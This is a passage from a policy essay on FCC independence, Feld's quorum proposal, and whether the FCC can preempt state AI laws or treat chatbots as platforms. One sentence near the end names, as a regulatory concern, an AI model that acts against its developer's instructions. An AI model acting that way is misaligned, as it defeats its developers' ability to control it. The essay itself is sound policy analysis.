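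Levin also reports that by July 2026 the FCC's media bureau had approved Nexstar's purchase of the broadcaster Tegna, although the deal exceeded the current 39% limit on national audience reach. Carr had proposed letting the FCC approve other deals above the limit when it judged them in the public interest. Levin warns that a commission controlled by one party could use this power to let only friendly broadcasters grow.

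The FCC also had a pending petition from a conservative group to deny licence renewals to Disney's ABC stations, partly because of alleged political bias in the network's programmes. Levin doubts the courts would let the agency take those licences away. But a threat can influence a broadcaster long before a court rules on it.

The Nexstar decision went against Feld's advice. In the 2025 debate, he had said media concentration was the first thing to fix, because Nexstar and Sinclair had been able to keep Jimmy Kimmel's ABC show off their stations in perhaps a quarter of the country. He had also admitted that nobody was going to make either company sell stations.

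### Feld's quorum rule

Feld had expected *Humphrey's Executor* to be overruled, and in the Technology Policy Institute debate he suggested a partial replacement. By law the FCC needs three members for a quorum, the minimum for formal decisions, and no party may hold more than a bare majority of the seats. Under his proposal, the FCC would also lack a quorum if all its members came from the same party. The whole agency would then shut down, including the routine work its staff can now do without the commissioners. Companies couldn't transfer licences or get toys certified for Christmas, and Feld hopes they would complain enough to force the president to appoint someone from the other party.

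The ruling leaves some room for Feld's rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists quorum rules among the options Congress still has. But the Supreme Court wrote that Congress may not "saddle" a president with officers he cannot work with. Feld's rule would penalise a president for having no commissioners from the other party, though it wouldn't protect any particular commissioner. A post on Notice & Comment, written before the ruling, argued that if a president can dismiss all the opposition members, Congress can't make him nominate them. A court could easily apply the same reasoning to Feld's rule.

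The practical weaknesses are more serious. Levin notes that a president could fill the seat with a loyal supporter from outside his own party. Gomez, a Democrat, was on the commission throughout the events Feld and Levin describe, so the rule would have stopped none of them. The Congressional Research Service also mentions supermajority voting, which could give the minority party a veto. That would be a stronger check, but it would also let the minority block useful rules, and it would do little about staff decisions.

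The quorum rule would work even less well for platforms. Broadcasters need the FCC's permission to operate, so they suffer if it closes. Most of Feld's platform rules restrict what companies may do, so a dominant platform might welcome its regulator's closure.

Overlapping federal enforcement has lost some of its value. The Justice Department could still correct an FCC that neglected competition, as it did with AT&T, but it is a poor check on a president who can dismiss the heads of both agencies. State enforcement and private lawsuits are better protection against such a president, who controls neither.

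### Hazlett's and Jamison's objections

Hazlett disagrees that Carr hijacked the public interest standard. In the Technology Policy Institute debate, he said the standard had always invited abuse and the current administration had only given it a different political slant. He cited early threats against socialist and left-wing stations, and FCC chairman Newton Minow's threats to broadcasters' licences in the 1960s. By Hazlett's account, Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the 1927 Radio Act, later described the standard as the loosest the courts would accept. If anything has to replace it, Hazlett would use a consumer welfare test.

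Feld replied that the standard is flexible but limited by the rest of the statute, precedent and, "until now, independence". By his own account, one of those limits is gone. Hazlett's examples come from decades when the FCC was supposed to be independent, so independence was never a complete safeguard. Hazlett's argument is stronger on this point. Congress could separately write into law the duties that Feld uses as his best examples of the standard's value, such as emergency alerts and equal advertising rates for candidates.

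Feld's stronger argument was that abolishing the standard wouldn't stop political pressure. He pointed to the merger of the advertising companies Omnicom and IPG. The FTC, which doesn't use the broadcast standard, made them promise not to withhold advertising from conservative outlets. Hazlett conceded that the standard isn't the only means of coercion. But the example is also a problem for Feld, because a platform regulator with power over mergers could apply the same kind of pressure.

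Feld replies with the example of the Cable Act of 1984. He said that Congress had removed the FCC's authority over cable, along with most of the power of local governments, and left the rest to the market. The results were so unpopular that Congress almost completely reversed itself eight years later. The reversal is good evidence against leaving an entrenched cable company unsupervised, but Feld overstates how far the Act deregulated cable. In his book, he cites the same Act as an expansion of the FCC's authority because it added a section on cable to the Communications Act.

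The cable episode also doesn't refute Hazlett's main complaint about competition, that the FCC had used the public interest standard to keep cable out. Feld agrees in his book that the agency held cable back. Congress can stop a regulator from blocking newcomers and still control the prices of a company that faces little competition.

Jamison goes further than Hazlett and would close the FCC. He argues that the telephone monopolies it was created to regulate are gone and that streaming has ended the scarcity of channels. As that original work disappears, he says, the agency has become a convenient political tool. He would end content oversight of broadcasters and common carrier rules for telecommunications, and move consumer protection, equipment approval and the management of radio frequencies to other agencies.

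Feld's history of cable is a fair answer to the claim that competition makes regulation unnecessary, since prices kept rising after nearly every system had passed the legal test for competition. Jamison himself acknowledges that some network providers still face little competition in parts of the country. Jamison's argument about politics is stronger, because an FCC chairman would have much less to threaten stations with if the government had no say over what they broadcast.

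Moving the other work elsewhere wouldn't make it less political. Jamison, writing before *Slaughter*, lists protection from dismissal among the features that make a commission effective, because companies invest more when rules are stable. He also credits the FCC with resisting Trump's pressure, during his first term, to regulate social media, which suggests that its independence once helped it withstand political pressure. Two companies whose signals interfere would still need a neutral engineer to settle the dispute, and in another agency that engineer's superiors would probably answer to the president too.

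## How far the argument reaches AI

Feld wrote his plan for platforms in 2019. He doesn't appear to have written a similar plan for AI, or to have proposed an AI regulator, common carriage for AI models or licensing for their developers. He has addressed the narrower questions of how the FCC should deal with AI inside communications networks and whether it can override state AI laws.

### AI inside the network

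On 13 July 2023 the FCC and the National Science Foundation held a workshop on AI in telecommunications. In his prepared remarks, *What is the FCC's Role in Artificial Intelligence?*, Feld warned against making policy in a panic. ChatGPT had been public for less than eight months, and he thought its human manner had set off an "uncanny valley freakout", a reference to the unease people feel at a machine that seems almost human. Rules written in that mood would poorly suit what he called "insanely boring technical" AI, such as software that fits more traffic into the same radio frequencies.

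Feld proposed three jobs for the FCC. It should encourage new tools while keeping the networks running, because hundreds of millions of people rely on them around the clock. It should coordinate companies whose networks depend on each other by setting common standards and sometimes making them share information. It should also make sure engineers build in inclusion, privacy and protection from abuse from the start.

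Feld supported the third job with the history of GPS in mobile phones. When someone called 911 from a fixed line, the dispatcher knew where the line was. Phone masts could locate a mobile caller only roughly, so by Feld's account the FCC made GPS compulsory around 2007. The people involved were thinking about ambulances, and nobody raised privacy. Apps later collected the location data and companies sold it. Feld suggests that this might have gone differently if a few consumer advocates had taken part. That is possible, but phone makers would probably have added GPS for maps anyway, and the FCC had no control over the app market that developed later.

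His other case is more convincing. Internet technology let telephone companies split their networks into parts that different firms ran, which brought more competition and new services. But the networks then began to have "sunny day outages", failures with no storm or other outside cause, which could cut off millions of people in several states. Engineers sometimes needed days to find the fault because no company was responsible for the whole network. Feld blames "reckless cheerleaders", who had insisted that the FCC would scare off innovators by even studying the change. The agency set basic standards only after the outages had begun.

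AI tools could repeat the problem if several companies' systems adjust connected networks at once and nobody is responsible for tracing failures. Feld also warned that a traffic management tool can favour some traffic for business reasons while appearing to improve efficiency. These concerns involve networks and airwaves that the FCC already oversees, and are not a basis for it to regulate chatbots.

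### Why Feld thinks the FCC cannot override state AI laws

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FCC to examine whether state AI laws interfere with its work. Carr then said the agency might find ways to override some of them. Feld replied in September, in Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, that the FCC cannot do so, although he added that nobody can be sure what the current Supreme Court would do.

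Feld begins with the Constitution, which lets Congress regulate commerce between the states. State law gives way only once Congress has used that power. Until then, a state may pass laws that affect business elsewhere, as long as it doesn't discriminate against out-of-state businesses. California, for example, may ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, including those raised in other states.

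Congress can displace state law by saying so in a statute, by regulating a field so fully that it leaves states no room, or by letting an agency make rules that state law may not contradict. Feld finds no statute that displaces state AI laws, and the Communications Act expressly leaves states a role in communications. That leaves the FCC's own rules, but an agency with no power to regulate something cannot stop a state from regulating it. The Congressional Research Service had reached much the same view that May, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025).

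Whether the FCC can regulate AI depends on two definitions in the Communications Act. Telecommunications means sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content", as a telephone company does with a caller's words. A company that sells this to the public provides a telecommunications service, which the FCC may regulate as common carriage under Title II. An information service offers a capability for generating, storing, processing or retrieving information "via telecommunications", and the FCC has little direct authority over such services. A chatbot takes the user's words and generates different ones, so it can't be a telecommunications service.

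Carr relied on Section 253 of the Act, which he said lets the FCC step in when a state or local law blocks "modern infrastructure". Feld points out that the section instead forbids state and local rules that prohibit, or have the effect of prohibiting, providing a "telecommunications service".

The FCC's remaining option would be ancillary authority, its limited power over matters related to those Congress told it to regulate. It has used this power to override state rules on internet telephone service. Feld thinks two decisions of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rule it out for AI. In *American Library Association v. FCC*, the court refused to let the agency require copy protection in television equipment, because its authority covers the transmission and not what happens before or after. In *MPAA v. FCC*, the court rejected a requirement for narrated descriptions of what is on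 screen, for blind viewers, because it forced broadcasters to create particular content, which Congress hadn't authorised. A chatbot's answer is also content, and the model generates it before any network carries it.

Feld also makes the bolder claim that a chatbot reached over broadband may not be an information service at all. He argues that because courts now class broadband itself as an information service, the chatbot no longer arrives "via telecommunications." This confuses telecommunications, the act of transmission, with a telecommunications service, the sale of transmission to the public. If broadband is an information service, then by definition some telecommunications underlies it. Feld doesn't need this claim to conclude that the FCC lacks authority. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia reach the same conclusion from the safer position that AI is "a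 classic information service," in Arizona and other states' *Reply Comments* (2025).

### The power the FCC gave away

Feld's favourite part of the story is how the FCC got into this position. In 2018 its chairman, Ajit Pai, moved broadband out of Title II to end net neutrality, the rules against internet providers blocking or slowing websites. Pai also tried to stop the states from writing their own rules, but in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) the D.C. Circuit held that where the agency can't regulate, it "equally lacks the power to preempt state law". The FCC returned broadband to Title II in 2024. The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, reversed that and ruled that the statute itself makes broadband an information service. Pai had wanted as little regulation as possible, but he left his successors unable to block state regulation. Feld says he had been warning the FCC about this result since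 2010.

The irony applies fully to broadband but only partly to AI. If the FCC still had Title II authority over broadband, it could probably override a state law that kept a company from offering broadband. It couldn't override a state law about what chatbots tell children, because a chatbot isn't a telecommunications service.

The FCC is now trying to regain some of its lost authority. In June 2026 it proposed that Section 253 should protect any network able to carry telecommunications services, even if the network also carries other services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026) notes that the agency gave state regulation of broadband rates as an example of a rule it would presume unlawful. A cable industry group supports the FCC's position on rates, according to Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate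 Regs*. The FCC had asked about such mixed networks in 2025, and Feld took this as a sign that the agency knew it had to find a telecommunications service somewhere.

### The case for preemption and the states' reply

On 30 September 2025, the FCC released an inquiry about wired networks, asking whether state AI laws might be prohibiting telecommunications service. In a proposal about wireless networks, it also invited the public to "provide legal theories" for overriding such laws, according to HWG LLP's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025). The FCC probably would not have needed to ask for theories if it were confident of its authority.

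Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) reports that the trade association INCOMPAS said preemption would be "targeted" and wouldn't regulate AI models in general. It said preemption would apply to state limits on AI in "network management, fraud prevention, or permitting automation". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce likewise gave the example of software that finds and repairs faults.

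Feld doesn't fully answer this. Section 253 concerns a state or local law's effect on telecommunications service, even if the law regulates something else. For example, the FCC can override a city's permit fee if the fee effectively keeps a telephone company out. If a state required a human to review every decision by an AI system to block a suspected scam call, a company that handles millions of calls a day might have a good case against the law under section 253. Feld writes that AI "doesn't touch a telecommunications service anywhere", which is true of chatbots but hard to reconcile with his 2023 remarks about AI running the networks.

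The attorneys general address the point better. They cite a Ninth Circuit ruling that a law must actually or effectively prohibit service, not just possibly do so, and they note that the FCC identified no such law. They also object that neither the agency nor its supporters defined AI. INCOMPAS's list included customer service and workforce management, which telephone companies share with every other business. On that reading, the attorneys general write, the FCC could bar a state court from disciplining a lawyer who had electronically filed a brief full of invented citations.

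The state laws they want to protect cover faked political videos, rents set by algorithm, scams, and the right to opt out of important automated decisions. None of these laws prevents anyone from running a telephone network. The FCC could perhaps override a particular law that did, but that would fall far short of displacing state AI law as a whole.

Feld's argument concerns only what the FCC may do under current law. It doesn't commit him to leaving AI to the states, and in his book he gave state rules written for platforms less protection than general consumer law.

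### The executive order and the stalled proceeding

On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It makes three complaints about state AI laws: fifty sets of rules are hard on start-ups, some laws force models to produce biased or false results, and some regulate beyond the state's borders. The order created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states, and directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that have them. It also directed the FCC chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

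Feld wrote before the order, but his reasoning applies more strongly to it because the FCC would be writing rules for AI developers directly, not just removing obstacles for a network. The complaint about fifty sets of rules is serious, especially for a small company, but it is a reason for Congress to act, since a president can't give an agency authority that Congress withheld.

Six days later Carr told a Senate committee that the FCC would open the proceeding and was "open-minded" about the outcome, according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be 'open-minded' on Trump order* (2025). Commissioner Gomez called the agency's authority "very dubious".

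The FCC's deadline falls 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes its list. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the list, due on 11 March 2026, hadn't appeared by late April. The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), published in August, lists no proceeding on AI disclosure, though it covers only rules likely to matter to many small businesses and other small organisations. The wireless proposal was still pending then. The wired inquiry had led to the June proposal, which mainly concerns permit deadlines and fees. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the June proposal mentions no AI laws. The final round of comments was due on 5 November.

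The main contest over preempting state AI laws is now at the FTC and in Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that in July the FTC sought comment on a statement that federal law can implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants a federal minimum that leaves stronger state laws in force. Any of these bills would provide the statute that Feld says preemption lacks.

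### Whether a chatbot is a platform

Feld hasn't applied his platform definition to chatbots, so what follows is an inference from the 2019 book. A chatbot meets several of his criteria, since people reach it over the internet, it is open to the public, and users do more than watch. But a platform must also bring different groups together, and someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter deals only with the company that runs it. In this respect, a chatbot is closer to Netflix, which Feld excludes, than to YouTube.

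Network effects are the bigger obstacle, because a chatbot doesn't connect its users to each other as a telephone does. A company may use its users' conversations to improve the model, but that benefit is weaker and less direct than Feld's definition requires.

A chatbot company could still run a platform as part of its business. If it let shops sell through the chatbot, it would bring buyers and sellers together, and each group would gain as the other grew. Feld's law would then cover the marketplace but not the chatbot's letter-writing.

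Companies also sell access to their models to other firms, which build products on them. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a report published by Vanderbilt University, treats the models as platforms for this reason. It points out that a company selling access while running its own chatbot has a conflict of interest, and recommends a neutrality rule. Feld's definition fits this business badly, since one developer gains little when another signs up. The old test for common carriage fits better, because it depends only on whether a business serves the public at large and whether refusal does serious harm. The seriousness of the harm would depend on the alternatives. A start-up that can switch to another model in a week loses little if it is excluded, but one that has spent a year adapting its product to a single model could go out of business.

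Some of Feld's tools would work well for AI. Data portability might do more for chatbots than for social networks, because people can move their saved conversations and preferences to a new service without leaving friends behind. The telephone rule against exploiting competitors' information would work well too. A telephone company could see who a burglar-alarm firm's customers were. Similarly, a model company can see how developers use its model, and could copy their most successful products.

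Interconnection rules are less useful for AI, since chatbots have no calls to exchange. They would matter more for an AI assistant that shops or books for a user, but the duty to open up would then fall on the marketplace. As in cable, some kinds of discrimination are easier to detect than others. A regulator can compare the prices and terms that a model company offers to different developers. Deciding whether a chatbot recommended the right toaster is as hard as judging a search ranking, and harder to test if the answer changes with the wording of the question.

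All these rules concern who gets access and on what terms. They do nothing about a model that gives false medical advice, helps a criminal break into a computer, or acts against its developer's instructions. A duty to serve everyone could make misuse worse unless the company could refuse dangerous customers, though Feld accepts justified exclusions. Limiting the strictest rules to dominant firms, as he does for platforms, wouldn't help much either, because a small company's model can also be dangerous. The FRONTIER Act covers subjects closer to these risks, such as audits and incident reports. Feld's lesson from the telephone outages, that someone must have the specific job of finding out what went wrong, is also more relevant to them.

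### Wheeler's lesson from 1996

Tom Wheeler, who wrote the foreword to Feld's book, goes further than Feld in applying telephone history to AI. His Brookings essay, *Governing the AI Transition*, treats the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as an attempt by government to manage technological change. Telephone, broadcasting and cable each had their own rules until digital networks could carry all three. Wheeler concludes that lawmakers must decide whether to regulate "technology or power", and stresses the importance of an expert agency. Wheeler (2026) also warns that lawmakers "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today".

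Others have drawn on the same history. On 9 February 2026, panelists at a Washington conference said that AI and the digital economy may need a new federal agency (Broadband Breakfast, *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists*, 2026). In Senate testimony that July, Asad Ramzanali called the lessons of telecom history "far from perfect analogs" but said they still offer some precedents (*Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026). As one precedent, he cited Congress's investigation of fraud after the dot-com bubble burst, though he would rather Congress looked into AI financing before a crash.

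The fight over Section 253 supports Wheeler's warning about definitions. In 1996 Congress distinguished services that transmit information from those that process it, and that distinction still largely determines whether the FCC may preempt a state AI law. A statute that regulated companies based on their power would stay useful longer, because it could cover the largest AI companies even as their products changed. But it would not cover a small developer with a dangerous model. To do that, Congress would have to regulate the technology as well.
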